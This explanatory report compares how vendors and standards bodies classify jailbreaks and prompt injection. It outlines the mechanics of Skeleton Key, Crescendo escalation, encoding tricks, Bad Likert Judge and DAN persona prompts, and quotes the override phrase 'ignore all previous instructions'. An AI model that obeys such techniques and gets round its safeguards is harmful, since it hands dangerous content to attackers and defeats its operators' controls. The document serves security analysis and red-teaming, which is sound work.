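# How jailbreak techniques are classified, and how results are compared across vendors and threat-intelligence reports

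## What a jailbreak classification sorts, and who publishes one

A jailbreak is an input that a user writes to make an AI system do something its safeguards are meant to prevent. Most of these systems are chatbots and agents that run on large language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to answer questions and carry out tasks. Developers train the models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for help with malware or weapons, and many add filters around the model. Researchers have been finding ways past both since the AI boom began in late 2022. The Spokesman-Review's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* describes how researchers in Italy got past the safeguards of 31 systems by writing their requests in verse.

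Many organisations classify jailbreaks and publish figures on how often they succeed, but they have no common vocabulary. The newspaper's list, for example, mixes general methods, such as role-play and "token smuggling", with the brand names of particular attacks, such as Crescendo and Echo Chamber. Nobody could tell from the names which of these overlap.

### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Publishers agree on the core definition of a jailbreak. *Announcing a New Standard for AI Security Measurement*, from the AI benchmarking industry consortium MLCommons, defines it as user-provided input intended to circumvent safety constraints. Microsoft defines it more loosely as any technique that can cause a system's guardrails to fail. Under either definition, what counts as a jailbreak depends on what the operator set out to prevent. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, does not try to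 stop users from extracting Claude's system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) and publishes it itself. The US standards agency NIST (2025) lists system-prompt extraction as an attacker goal, under privacy. A report that counts system-prompt leaks as jailbreaks will therefore list more jailbreaks than one that follows Anthropic.

In indirect prompt injection, a third party rather than the user writes the instructions and hides them in material that the system reads, such as an email or a web page. The user may not know about them. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* gives the example of an instruction planted in a forum post. When someone asks an AI system to summarise the discussion, the summary sends that person to a phishing site. The attacker needs control over the outside material but doesn't need access to the chat.

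The distinction is clear enough, but publishers use the terms for it inconsistently. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software security risks, treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection in *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*. *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind MLCommons' classification, does the same and restricts "jailbreaking" to the evasion of safety policy. The bug-bounty programme 0DIN uses the two terms as synonyms in *Quantifying the Unruly*, while IBM treats them as different techniques. Microsoft reverses the hierarchy and divides jailbreaks into two families: "classic" jailbreaks by an authorised user, and indirect prompt injection by a third party.

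The programmer Simon Willison (2024) has argued against merging the terms "prompt injection" and "jailbreaking", based on how an application assembles its prompt. In the definitions that *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions* reproduces, prompt injection is possible only when an application combines a developer's trusted text with untrusted text from someone else, and the attack targets that application. Jailbreaking attacks the safety filters inside the model, whether or not an application combines text this way. For this reason Willison, in a post on NIST's earlier *Adversarial Machine Learning*, called it a mistake to classify jailbreaking as prompt injection.

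NIST's 2025 edition comes close to Willison's position. It uses "direct prompting attack" for attacks in which the attacker is the system's main user. Direct prompt injection is the subset in which the user's instructions come after more trusted ones, such as a system prompt. A jailbreak is a direct prompting attack that aims to get round restrictions on output, so it may or may not be an injection. Older reports need careful reading because they may use the terms differently. According to SC Media, OWASP's 2023 description of prompt injection was close to that of a jailbreak, but by 2025 OWASP distinguished more clearly between direct and indirect forms.

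"Direct prompt injection" in one report and "jailbreak" in another may well mean the same attack. But a Microsoft total for "jailbreaks" may include instructions hidden in emails, which MLCommons leaves out of its scheme.

### Attack, hazard, failure and severity

Publishers who agree on what a jailbreak is may still label different aspects of it: how the prompt works, what harm the response could do, which part of the system failed, or how serious the result is. Maple and colleagues keep the first two strictly apart. They define an attack as a mechanism for getting hazardous behaviour, such as an encoding trick, and a hazard as a potential source of harm, such as a privacy violation. Mechanisms and hazards have a many-to-many relationship. NIST justifies its own scheme on similar grounds, arguing that the ways round a restriction are often the same whatever the developer wanted to restrict,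 so one can classify them without listing the kinds of misuse.

For example, suppose a school runs a homework assistant. The school has told the model not to reveal the answers to this week's quiz, and a filter checks incoming messages for the quiz questions. A pupil sends one of the questions in Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols. The filter misses the encoded question, and the model decodes it and prints the answer.

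| What the label describes | Label for the pupil's attack | A change that would alter the label |
|---|---|---|
| How the prompt works | Encoding | The pupil asks the assistant to play a teacher reading from the answer sheet |
| What harm results | Cheating in a quiz | The pupil encodes a request for an insulting rhyme about a classmate |
| Which part fails | The filter on incoming messages, then the model's own refusal | The school removes the filter, so that only the model can fail |
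| How serious it is | Low: one pupil sees one answer | The assistant can also post to a page that the whole class reads |

Four reports on this one event could correctly carry the headings "encoding attack", "academic misconduct", "input filter bypass" and "low severity", and readers could mistake them for reports of different events. Readers could also mistake different techniques for the same one, since two reports that both use the label "policy violation" may describe an encoded question and a role-play, which have only the outcome in common.

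Publishers disagree most about what they are rating when they rate severity. Microsoft argues that a jailbreak technique should have no severity of its own, because severity depends on the consequences of the whole event. A technique that shows harmful text to one user causes a limited incident, but the same technique causes a worse one in a system that takes automated actions. Anthropic proposes to score individual jailbreaks by what they add to the tools attackers already have and by how easily attackers could find and use them. Anthropic's score also rests on consequences, but it covers attackers in general, while Microsoft rates a particular incident, so a "high" from one is no evidence of a "high" from the other.

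### Families, techniques and prompts

Labels also differ in how much they cover. A label can name a single prompt, a technique (a reusable way of writing such prompts), or a family of techniques that a classification groups under one heading. For example, "Do Anything Now", or DAN, is a well-known prompt with many variants that tells a chatbot to act as a persona without rules. NIST gives it as an example of role-play, a technique it places in the family of "competing objectives", attacks that set a model's instruction-following against its safety training.

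Any count of "techniques" depends on whether the author counted broad categories, specific approaches or individual examples. NIST names three broad categories of direct prompting technique: optimisation-based attacks, manual methods and automated red teaming with models. Its manual methods fall into two groups, each with four approaches. A summary of the same pages could therefore report three techniques or eight manual ones, or more if it separately counted Morse code and the ROT13 cipher, which NIST gives as examples of a single approach.

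Combining techniques inflates the numbers much faster. The non-profit FAR.AI (2026), in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard*, started from more than 60 publicly documented techniques and combined them into 1,500 attacks for each model it tested. It reported 448 "distinct universal jailbreaks" on the model Grok 4.5 and 249 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. These totals exceed the number of techniques because they count assembled attacks. Sixty techniques can form 1,770 different pairs, without counting larger combinations or changes in wording, and two of the 448 jailbreaks may share most of their techniques.

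The count also depends on how the testers searched. Of the 448 attacks on Grok 4.5, 63 came from 1,000 random assemblies and, judging by how the figures add up, 385 came from 500 expert-guided ones. An attack counted only if it succeeded on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a risk domain. FAR.AI's zero for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol therefore means that no attack cleared this threshold, though some requests may still have got through. Maple and colleagues count differently again, because they classify reusable classes of attack and never a single handcrafted prompt.

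### The parts of a test

Four terms are enough to understand the tests behind published success rates. The target is the exact system under attack, meaning the model version and its settings, interface and detectors. A detector is a classifier in the deployed system that flags or blocks suspicious inputs or harmful outputs. Anthropic runs such classifiers alongside Claude Fable 5 and sets them to block some harmless cybersecurity requests too, for a margin of safety. The same model without them would be a different and probably easier target.

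The judge is the person, rule or model that decides whether an attack succeeded. It is part of the test, not the target, though both the detector and the judge may be language models that look for harmful text. In the automated testing that NIST describes, one model writes the attacks, a second is the target, and a third component judges the target's answers, without human involvement.

The attack success rate, or ASR, is the share of harmful requests in a test for which the judge recorded a success. A model can answer the same input differently each time, as Microsoft points out, so the number of attempts behind a rate matters. Some publishers state that number. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, gives the chance that a single attempt breaks the model. Others, such as the security research group Unit 42, publish a comparison. Unit 42 reported that one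 technique, which has the model write examples to match points on a rating scale, raised the ASR by more than 60% on average over plain attack prompts. It tested six models but withheld their names, so readers can't compare that figure with results for a named model.

### Who publishes classifications, and for what

AI developers mostly want to fix the jailbreaks others find and tell the people affected. Microsoft committed to warning the other developers concerned about each new technique, then publishing how it works, how it performed in tests, what Microsoft changed in its own systems, and how others might detect it. Anthropic takes reports of possible cyber jailbreaks from outside researchers and wants a severity scale so that developers and governments can discuss risks in the same terms. Its reason is pressing, because an alleged jailbreak of narrow scope led the US government to shut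 down access to Claude Fable 5 days after its launch, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. The article also complains that outsiders often have no way to report a jailbreak to a developer.

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, published a first draft of a common rating for jailbreaks that defeat cybersecurity safeguards. The Forum's members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, according to Kumari's *Explained*. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* reports that the Forum is taking comments until December 21 and advises against relying on the draft before then.

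Security vendors use their research to improve and advertise the protection they sell. They usually publish one new technique at a time and give it a memorable name. This helps with writing detection rules, but a vendor has little reason to point out that its discovery is a variant of someone else's. 0DIN, by contrast, has a commercial need to decide which submissions to look at first, so it built a numerical score.

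Threat-intelligence teams track real attackers. They treat a jailbreak as one step in an operation that may also involve malware, stolen accounts and a victim, and their labels only have to be precise enough for them to recognise the same behaviour next time. These teams often belong to companies that have other roles. Microsoft, for example, develops AI systems, sells security products and runs a threat-intelligence group, so readers can't tell from its name on a report which purpose the labels serve.

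Standards bodies write for organisations that must account for their risks. Maple and colleagues put the NIST and OWASP frameworks in this group and say that they suit risk registers (the lists in which an organisation records its risks), audit reports and conversations with non-technical staff. NIST says in the abstract of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) that it aims to provide a common language to inform other standards and practice guides. Presenting the 2025 edition, Apostol Vassilev added that its new index lets people refer to attacks more precisely and should help companies build products that check compliance. Maple and colleagues object that such frameworks are too coarse to place individual prompts. This is a little unfair to NIST, which groups attacks by the attacker's objectives at the top level but also names role-play, encoding and other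 mechanisms further down.

Benchmark makers need classes for sampling and scoring. No test can include every prompt, so the classes determine which ones are included, and Maple and colleagues warn that well-known styles such as role-play tend to crowd out less visible ones. A model whose developer had worked hard on defending against role-play would then look more robust than it is. For the same reason, they want each prompt to belong to exactly one class, which a risk register does not require.

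Academics classify jailbreaks mainly to support experiments and red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses before others do. Their schemes often give the most detail about how prompts work, but they vary with the research question. The schemes that Maple and colleagues review include one based on the security goals of confidentiality, integrity and availability, and another designed only for education.

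## Microsoft's label "forced instruction-following" and its other schemes

Microsoft has several schemes for classifying attacks on AI systems, and its teams do not all use the same one. Its hardest label to interpret is "Explicit: forced instruction-following", which it applies to an attack called Skeleton Key in a blog post of 26 June 2024, *Mitigating Skeleton Key, a new type of generative AI jailbreak technique*. The post does not explain the phrase, so readers have to infer what they can from the attack itself and from where Microsoft's other schemes would put it.

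### What Skeleton Key does

In a Skeleton Key attack, the user asks the model to add a rule rather than drop its existing ones. Under the new rule, the model should answer every request and put a warning before any answer that might be offensive, harmful or illegal. In the school example, the pupil would tell the homework assistant that it may answer anything, even quiz questions, as long as it writes "spoiler" first. An assistant that agrees has not dropped any rule outright, but it now answers, with a warning, requests it used to refuse.

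Microsoft's *pyrit.executor.attack.SkeletonKeyAttack* describes how PyRIT, the company's open-source red-teaming toolkit, carries out the attack in two steps. PyRIT first sends a message that sets up the new rule, then sends the harmful request separately. The user can make that request openly. Microsoft contrasts this with the Crescendo attack, in which the user approaches the subject indirectly over several turns.

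Mark Russinovich, chief technology officer of Microsoft Azure, found the attack more or less by accident. In The Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast's *Mark Russinovich Talks Jailbreaks* (2024), where the attack is still called Masterkey, he recalls asking Meta's Llama 3 for its system prompt. The model replied that it had only guidelines, and then agreed to modify them. Some other models complied only after he claimed that the users were trained in ethics and safety. The attack therefore seems to combine a new rule with a reason to accept it. Another publisher could reasonably have classified it by the reason, as a kind of social engineering.

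A model can accept the new rule and still refuse the request. In the sample run in *Skeleton Key Attack (Single-Turn)*, a page of Microsoft's PyRIT documentation, the target agrees to add warnings, then declines the harmful request that follows. A tester who counted the agreement as a jailbreak would have wrongly recorded a success.

### The 2024 tests

Microsoft tested the attack in April and May 2024 and reported that it worked on seven models: Meta's Llama 3 70B Instruct, Google's Gemini Pro, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, Mistral Large, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and Cohere's Command R+. The requests covered explosives, bioweapons, political content, self-harm, racism, drugs, graphic sex and violence. Microsoft said all seven models complied fully, with the warnings attached. It didn't report the number of requests or attempts, so readers can't calculate an attack success rate.

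The targets are also not entirely clear. Microsoft marks Llama and Gemini as "base" and the other five as "hosted" without explaining either word. "Base" can't have its usual meaning of a model not yet trained to follow instructions, because the Llama model on the list is an "Instruct" version. One guess is that Microsoft ran Llama and Gemini without the filters of a commercial service.

GPT-4, an older model than GPT-4o, resisted the attack when the request to change the rules came in the user's message, but not when it came in the system message (also called the system prompt). Most applications built on GPT-4 don't let users write the system message, but people who use the model directly through its API can. Whether GPT-4 was vulnerable therefore depends on how it was accessed, and a report that gave only the model's name would omit this.

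Microsoft concluded that attackers found it harder to override GPT-4's behaviour because the model separates system messages from user messages. That is plausible, but Microsoft does not explain why GPT-4o failed to resist the attack. The results do not show how current models would respond, because the tested models are now old and Microsoft told the affected developers about the attack before publishing.

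### What the label might mean

Microsoft discusses the label in only one sentence, writing that the attack type "is known as" Explicit: forced instruction-following. It does not define the phrase, say who else uses it, or list any other types.

The following guesses are based on the label's wording, and Microsoft states none of them. The colon suggests that "Explicit" is a family and "forced instruction-following" a technique inside it. There may then also be an "Implicit" family, and Crescendo would be an obvious candidate for it because it uses indirect questions. "Instruction-following" suggests that the attack exploits the model's training to do as users ask, which would put it near NIST's "competing objectives".

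Even if these guesses are right, it is unclear whether the instruction to change the rules has to be explicit or the harmful request that follows it. If the pupil openly sets up the "spoiler" rule and then sends the quiz question in Base64, the instruction is explicit but the request is not, so the label applies only if it refers to the instruction. "Forced" is also unclear, because Russinovich got the models to comply by asking and giving reasons, and GPT-4 was able to refuse.

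The label "forced instruction-following" is missing from Microsoft's later material on Skeleton Key, including the PyRIT documentation and the outline of *AI Red Teaming 101*, a training series that covers the attack. *AIRT Wrapped* (Bryan, 2024), a set of slides by a leader of Microsoft's AI red team, lists ten names of techniques, including "suffix attacks" and "token smuggling", but not this label. The slides later place Skeleton Key beside Crescendo and multimodal attacks under the heading "New AI based risks". That heading describes novelty, so it will stop fitting Skeleton Key as the attack ages, even if the attack itself does not change.

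Microsoft does not appear to have published a written definition of "forced instruction-following". Russinovich also presented Skeleton Key in a talk at Microsoft's Build conference in 2024, and the video may include a spoken explanation of the term. Until a definition is found, it is safest to treat the term as another name for Skeleton Key. If a second report applies it to a different attack, readers will have no definition to check that use against.

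A more recent Microsoft label looks like a successor to "forced instruction-following". In March 2026, Microsoft (2026) described three kinds of "prompt abuse", the first of which is "Direct Prompt Override (Coercive Prompting)". Microsoft does not connect the two labels, although "coercive" and "forced" mean nearly the same thing. It defines coercive prompting as an attempt to force a system to ignore its rules, safety policies or system prompts. Skeleton Key has much the same effect, but its user asks for an extra rule. The definition is loose enough to cover Skeleton Key and most other jailbreaks.

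### The questions behind Microsoft's other schemes

Microsoft separates user jailbreaks from indirect prompt injection by who wrote the instructions. It applies this division consistently but keeps changing the names. On 4 June 2024, it counted both as jailbreaks. In the Skeleton Key post 22 days later, it equated jailbreaks with direct prompt injection, which leaves out the indirect kind. Ho also keeps "jailbreak" for the direct kind in *Safeguarding AI against 'jailbreaks' and other prompt attacks*, an article on Microsoft's news site. Elsewhere Microsoft writes of user prompt injection attacks (UPIA) and cross-prompt injection attacks (XPIA), which come from outside content such as a shared file. Skeleton Key counts as a user attack under all of these names.

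The red team uses an ontology, a fixed set of terms for describing an attack from beginning to end. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich et al., 2025) lists its parts: the system under attack, the actor, the actor's tactics, techniques and procedures, the weakness the attack exploited, and the impact. Tactics are the broad stages of an attack, techniques are the methods, and procedures are the exact steps. A record of Skeleton Key might list a user with ordinary access as the actor, "jailbreak" as the technique and the two messages as the procedure. The weakness would be that a user's message can alter the model's rules, and the impact would be harmful content.

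That record is a reconstruction, since Bullwinkel and colleagues mention Skeleton Key but never map it to the ontology. The ontology usefully keeps mechanism and harm in separate fields, but its technique field is less reliable. The red team fills that field with codes from MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Bullwinkel and colleagues code the jailbreak in one case study as "prompt injection" (AML.T0051) and the jailbreak in another as "LLM jailbreak" (AML.T0054). Different codes in two of the team's records are therefore weak evidence that the attacks worked differently.

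The Microsoft Security Response Center, which handles reports of flaws in the company's products, focuses on what an attacker could do to other people. Its current classification includes "inference manipulation", a class for flaws that let someone manipulate a model's responses without modifying the model. This class covers prompt injection and "input perturbation", which is altering a valid input, such as an image, so that the model's output is wrong. Microsoft rates a prompt injection as "critical" if the attacker could steal another user's data, or perform privileged actions on that user's behalf, without the user doing anything. If the user has to click on something first, the rating is "important".

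The centre classifies harmful text separately by subject, under eleven headings such as hate speech and self-harm, and decides only whether a report is in scope for investigation. Skeleton Key has no clear place in this scheme. Microsoft wrote in 2024 that the attack does not in itself give access to another user's data or control of the system, which leaves only the text that the model produces. The centre also considers whether the information is available elsewhere. Russinovich's standard test was to ask for instructions for a petrol bomb, which are easy to find online, so a report based on that test might well be out of scope. Skeleton Key could still count as prompt injection if someone used it on an agent that can reach other people's files. Bryan notes that attackers can combine jailbreaks with a system's tools to extract data.

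Prompt Shields is Microsoft's detector for both user attacks and hidden instructions in documents. Its subtypes describe patterns in the text. Microsoft lists four for user prompts: attempts to change system rules, embedded mock conversations, role-play and encoding attacks. In the 2024 post, Microsoft wrote that Prompt Shields detects and blocks Skeleton Key, but it didn't name a subtype. The closest is attempts to change system rules, though Skeleton Key matches neither of Microsoft's examples: requests for an unrestricted assistant, and instructions to ignore, forget or disregard the rules. The description includes the words "not limited to", so Skeleton Key probably still belongs there.

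Customers probably can't identify the attack's subtype by running it, because Microsoft's sample output shows only whether the detector found a jailbreak and whether it filtered the prompt. *Prompt Shields*, an earlier version of Microsoft's documentation, already defined four classes of user attack before the Skeleton Key post came out in June 2024, but Microsoft used an undefined label in the post.

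Microsoft also sorts attacks by the number of turns they take, but it classifies Skeleton Key inconsistently. Its training series teaches Skeleton Key alongside Crescendo in the episode on multi-turn attacks. Its PyRIT documentation lists the attack under "Single-Turn", on a page that also calls it "multi-step" and shows two messages from the user. The two teams are probably counting different things. Skeleton Key needs two messages, so it is multi-turn by a simple count. But the attacker can write both in advance, whereas in Crescendo each question builds on the model's last answer. Classifying the two attacks differently makes sense in a toolkit that separates fixed scripts from adaptive conversations.

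Two further schemes are of little use for identifying a jailbreak. Microsoft (2025) grouped attack techniques for an automated testing tool by complexity, as easy, moderate or difficult. In June 2026, Microsoft (2026) added seven failure modes to its red team's taxonomy of how AI agents fail, including "supply chain compromise", which covers the plugins and other outside components that agents rely on. Labels such as "moderate" and "supply chain compromise" do not describe how a prompt works.

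### One attack in seven schemes

| Scheme | What it sorts by | Where Skeleton Key goes | Who put it there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack type in the 2024 post | Not stated | Explicit: forced instruction-following | Microsoft |
| User or third party | Who wrote the instructions | User jailbreak | Microsoft |
| Number of turns | Messages needed, or whether the attacker adapts | Multi-turn in the post and training series, single-turn in PyRIT | Microsoft |
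| Red-team ontology | Each part of the attack separately | Jailbreak as the technique, harmful content as the impact | Inferred |
| Security response centre | Harm to other users' security | No clear place; the output goes under a content heading | Inferred |
| Prompt Shields subtypes | Pattern in the text | Probably "attempt to change system rules" | Inferred |
| Prompt abuse types of 2026 | Mixed | Loosely, "direct prompt override" | Inferred |

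The placements agree on little except that a user with legitimate access writes the attack. The Prompt Shields subtype and "direct prompt override" are also similar, since both cover a user's attempt to get a system to disregard its rules. But matching those two labels would not show that two reports describe Skeleton Key, because a one-line order to ignore all previous instructions fits both labels better.

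The most misleading similarity is the term "prompt injection", which Microsoft uses in two senses. The Skeleton Key post describes jailbreaks as "direct prompt injection attacks", while the response centre uses the term only for injections with a specific security impact. Prompt injection can be a critical vulnerability in the response centre's table, but this doesn't mean Microsoft regards Skeleton Key as critical, because the 2024 post rules out the impacts that earn the top rating.

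Microsoft labels Skeleton Key both "single-turn" and "multi-turn," so a reader who compared a PyRIT result with the training material might make the opposite mistake and count one technique as two.

### Reading any vendor's label

Other companies' labels present the same difficulties. Before matching two labels, a reader should look for each one's definition, the other labels in its scheme, the question the scheme was designed to answer, and the date.

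The definition matters because a category can be much wider than its name suggests. Microsoft's "Encoding Attacks" category includes ciphers, but also "generation styles" and other variations in natural language. On that definition, the Italian researchers' requests in verse could arguably count as encoding. "Role-Play" covers prompts that attribute emotions or opinions to the system, even if they don't ask it to play a character. When a vendor gives no definition, readers have to compare the descriptions of the attacks and ignore the label.

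Some of Microsoft's categories have no firm boundary. One of its examples for Prompt Shields is a prompt telling the model that it is now a chatbot with a new name and no restrictions. This fits both role-play and the attempt to change system rules, which covers requests for an unrestricted assistant, and Microsoft gives no rule for choosing between them. The boundaries are even less firm in the list for documents, where six of the ten subtypes describe what the hidden instructions are for, such as fraud or spreading malware. The other four repeat the user subtypes, which describe how the text works. A single email could be both "fraud" and "role-play", so two analysts could each pick a correct label and appear to disagree.

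When Prompt Shields blocks a jailbreak, Microsoft's security software can raise an alert. An example alert from Microsoft lists the tactics "Privilege Escalation" and "Defense Evasion", which are MITRE's terms for what an intruder is trying to achieve. Both terms would presumably stay the same if the attacker used a role-play instead of an encoding attack, so a reader can't infer from identical tactics that two attackers used the same technique.

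Dates matter because vendors sometimes revise their categories without changing the names. *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*, published by Microsoft's response centre in August 2023, used "command injection" instead of "prompt injection" because getting text into a prompt is a vulnerability only if the text substantially changes what the model does. The current version uses "prompt injection" and requires a security impact. In 2023 the centre also listed system prompt extraction as a type of vulnerability, but it now states that this is not a vulnerability. That change alone could lower a count of Microsoft vulnerabilities that spans the two versions.

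Old names can also remain in a product. Microsoft used to call the part of Prompt Shields that checks user prompts "Jailbreak risk detection". It has changed the name in the documentation, but the field in the sample output is still called "jailbreak", so a "jailbreak" entry in a customer's log and a current Microsoft page on "user prompt attacks" may refer to the same detection.

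## How vendors and standards bodies label the same attacks

Microsoft gives one term several meanings, and other organisations differ on how much "prompt injection" covers. It is one of ten top-level risks on OWASP's list, a single technique in MITRE ATLAS and the whole subject of a taxonomy from the security company CrowdStrike. In the scheme of 0DIN, Mozilla's bug-bounty programme, it is a minor heading with two techniques under it. HiddenLayer, which sells protection for AI systems, built its own taxonomy partly because it thought the term was too broad to be useful.

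A reader comparing two reports that use different classification schemes needs a crosswalk, a table that matches the labels in one scheme to those in the other. Building one requires knowing how many levels each scheme has and what criteria it uses to categorize attacks.

### OWASP, MITRE and NIST

OWASP publishes a flat list of ten risks for LLM applications. Practitioners again ranked prompt injection first in the current edition, released on 4 August 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists the other nine, which include data poisoning and improper output handling but not jailbreaking. The 2025 edition treated jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. Trend Micro's *What are the OWASP Top 10 risks for LLMs?* paraphrases that edition's definition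 of prompt injection as a user's input altering the model's behaviour or output in unintended ways, which covers almost any jailbreak.

The 2026 entry is even broader. The security company Invicti (2026) notes that it now covers attacks that cross between media, such as text and images, and attacks that persist in a system's memory. A report that cites "LLM01", OWASP's code for the entry, should therefore give the year.

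OWASP bases its ranking mainly on a vote. For the 2026 edition it also analysed real incidents for the first time, and Invicti reports that the incident data differed from the vote in places. Prompt injection ranks first, but fairly few incidents of it have been recorded. Its rank shows what practitioners worry about and is poor evidence of how often jailbreaks happen.

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2020) is much more detailed. The July 2026 release has 16 tactics, such as initial access and exfiltration. Each tactic contains techniques, some of which have sub-techniques, and each technique has an identifier. Prompt injection is AML.T0051, with sub-techniques for direct, indirect and "triggered" injection. A user's action or some other event sets off a triggered injection.

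MITRE ATLAS gives jailbreaking its own identifier, AML.T0054, and defines it by the result: the attacker gets the model to ignore or circumvent its safeguards and produce output it is meant to withhold. Altering a model's weights to remove its refusals also counts, so a jailbreak in ATLAS doesn't have to be an input.

The two identifiers overlap because MITRE's direct injection includes prompts from users who want harmful content. AML.T0054 is also very broad. MITRE describes nine common strategies for writing jailbreaks, including role-play, instruction override and obfuscation, but gives them no identifiers, so recording only "AML.T0054" does not distinguish an encoded question from a role-play. A third identifier, AML.T0068 ("LLM Prompt Obfuscation"), also covers encoding, along with text that an attacker hides from human readers by making it tiny or the same colour as the background.

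NIST classifies attacks first by the attacker's goal. The OECD's summary lists three goals (violating a system's availability, integrity or privacy) and two further dimensions, the attacker's access and knowledge. For generative AI, there is a fourth goal, "misuse violations", which Cisco explains as using a model's abilities to produce harmful content. In the school example, a pupil who encodes a request for an insulting rhyme is committing a misuse violation. If the pupil uses the same encoding to get the system prompt, the attack counts as a privacy violation instead.

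### The vendors' taxonomies

In the *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025), the networking and security company Cisco criticizes these three schemes for covering only "slices" of the problem. Cisco's own framework covers risks ranging from harmful output and poisoned data to collusion between agents, so jailbreaks are a small part of it.

The framework has four levels, which Cisco calls objectives, techniques, subtechniques and procedures. Axios' *Cisco lays out new framework for securing AI* (2025) reports nearly 20 top-level groups. OwnYourAI's *Revolutionizing AI Security*, a summary of the report, gives 19 objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques, plus a separate list of 25 kinds of harmful content. Separating the content list is sensible, but an attack's top-level group still depends on the attacker's goal, which the analyst often has to guess.

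HiddenLayer objects to guessing an attacker's intent, because an analyst can see the prompt and the system's response but not the intent, unless the attacker reveals it (Lu, 2026, *Updating HiddenLayer's APE Taxonomy*). The company's Adversarial Prompt Engineering (APE) taxonomy therefore separates what is visible from the attacker's objectives. The visible part covers prompts, techniques and tactics, which *About the APE Taxonomy* defines as groups of techniques that exploit the same mechanism, such as obfuscation. Objectives are grouped under confidentiality, integrity and availability. Analysts tag the technique first and add an objective only if the context supports one.

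This is probably the most convenient arrangement for a crosswalk, since method and motive always have separate fields. A prompt can still have more than one label, though. In *Introducing a Taxonomy of Adversarial Prompt Engineering*, Parker, Simpson and Lu (2025) accept that categories may overlap and that one prompt may use several techniques.

The 2025 version of APE listed "alignment bypass or jailbreak" as an objective, but HiddenLayer dropped that objective when it replaced the list in June 2026. Lu explains that getting past a model's alignment may only be a step towards something else, such as stealing data. The nearest objective is now "content policy violation", which has subtypes such as phishing and self-harm.

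CrowdStrike's *Taxonomy of Prompt Injection Methods*, which it acquired with the company Pangea, catalogues more than 220 named techniques for direct and indirect injection, each with a structured identifier. Not all of these are jailbreaks, because some are methods for third parties to plant instructions in documents. The taxonomy groups the techniques into a few broad classes. One is "evasive approaches", in which the attacker disguises an instruction before it reaches the model, for instance by encoding it or swapping letters for look-alike characters.

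0DIN's *Jailbreak Taxonomy Reference Tool* lists five categories (fictionalizing, language, possible worlds, rhetoric and stratagems), divided into 12 strategies and then 43 techniques. According to 0DIN's *Jailbreak Taxonomy*, the scheme comes from *Summon a Demon and Bind it*, a study of people who red-team language models. The scheme's categories follow the approaches those people reported, which may be why the techniques are so unevenly spread. The "Code and Encode" strategy has 13 techniques, while two other strategies have only one each.

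The reference tool also appears to contain editing errors. Five of the 12 strategies seem to have another strategy's description. The description of "Socratic Questioning", for example, is about making the model regenerate its answer, a technique listed under "Scatter Shot". 0DIN also describes "Deceptive Formatting" as prompt injection "in the most pure sense" but files it under "Meta Prompting", not "Prompt Injection". Anyone matching 0DIN's strategies may need to check the techniques listed under each one before relying on its description.

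### Names for single attacks

Some labels come from the article that announced an attack rather than from a classification scheme. The best-known example is Crescendo, an attack in which the user begins with harmless questions and moves gradually towards the forbidden subject. Mark Russinovich and Ahmed Salem named the attack and describe it for a general technical audience in *Crescendo* (2025).

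Crescendo has since become a category. MITRE lists "Multi-turn escalation / Crescendo" among its nine strategies, and HiddenLayer has a technique called "Crescendo", which it called "Crescendo Attacks" until June 2026. 0DIN calls the same idea "Escalating", and Innodata calls it "gradual steering" in its *LLM Jailbreaking Taxonomy* (2024), a list of the methods it teaches its red-teamers.

Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, coined the name for its rating-scale technique in *Bad Likert Judge*. The user has the model score a response for harmfulness before it writes any examples. Readers can use the name to find the article, but it doesn't define how much an attack can differ from the one described and still count as Bad Likert Judge. For example, it's unclear whether the name would still apply if the model ranked the responses instead of scoring them, or if the user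 put everything into one message.

Defining a category requires answering questions like these, which an article can leave open. Bad Likert Judge also does not fit neatly into the existing categories, because in MITRE's terms it combines at least three strategies: giving the model a role, asking for examples that contain the forbidden content, and spreading the attack over several turns.

0DIN also names its findings individually. Its disclosures include the tactics "Chemical Inquiry Escalation" and "Escalating Academic Deep Dive". Judging by the titles, both are probably forms of gradual escalation. The names distinguish one disclosure from another, but they don't reliably show whether two disclosures describe different kinds of attack.

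One technique can end up with several names when two teams discover it separately and name it after different features. If a prompt asks the model to play a librarian who reads Base64, one team might name the attack after the librarian and the other after the encoding. Researchers also rename their own techniques. Russinovich's Masterkey became Skeleton Key, and HiddenLayer's "Templating" is now "Response Priming".

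The same name can also refer to both manual and automated attacks. MITRE uses "Crescendo" for the strategy of escalating by hand, but also cites the Crescendo paper among approaches that automate such strategies. "We tested Crescendo" could therefore mean that a person held a conversation or that a program ran hundreds of them.

### Three attacks in six schemes

The crosswalk below covers three attacks: Skeleton Key, gradual escalation over several turns (as in Crescendo), and encoding the request, for instance in Base64.

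Each match describes the label in relation to the attack:

- An exact label covers the attack and little else.
- A broader label covers the attack and others besides.
- A narrower label covers only some forms of the attack.
- An overlapping label covers some forms of the attack, along with other attacks.
- "Absent" means that no label at that level fits.

| Scheme and level | Skeleton Key | Gradual escalation | Encoding the request |
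|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP 2025, risks | Prompt injection: broader | Prompt injection: broader | Prompt injection: broader |
| MITRE ATLAS, strategies under AML.T0054 | Instruction override: broader | Multi-turn escalation / Crescendo: exact | Obfuscation and transformation: broader |
| NIST 2025, direct prompting attacks | Competing objectives: broader | Direct prompting attack: broader | Encoding: exact |
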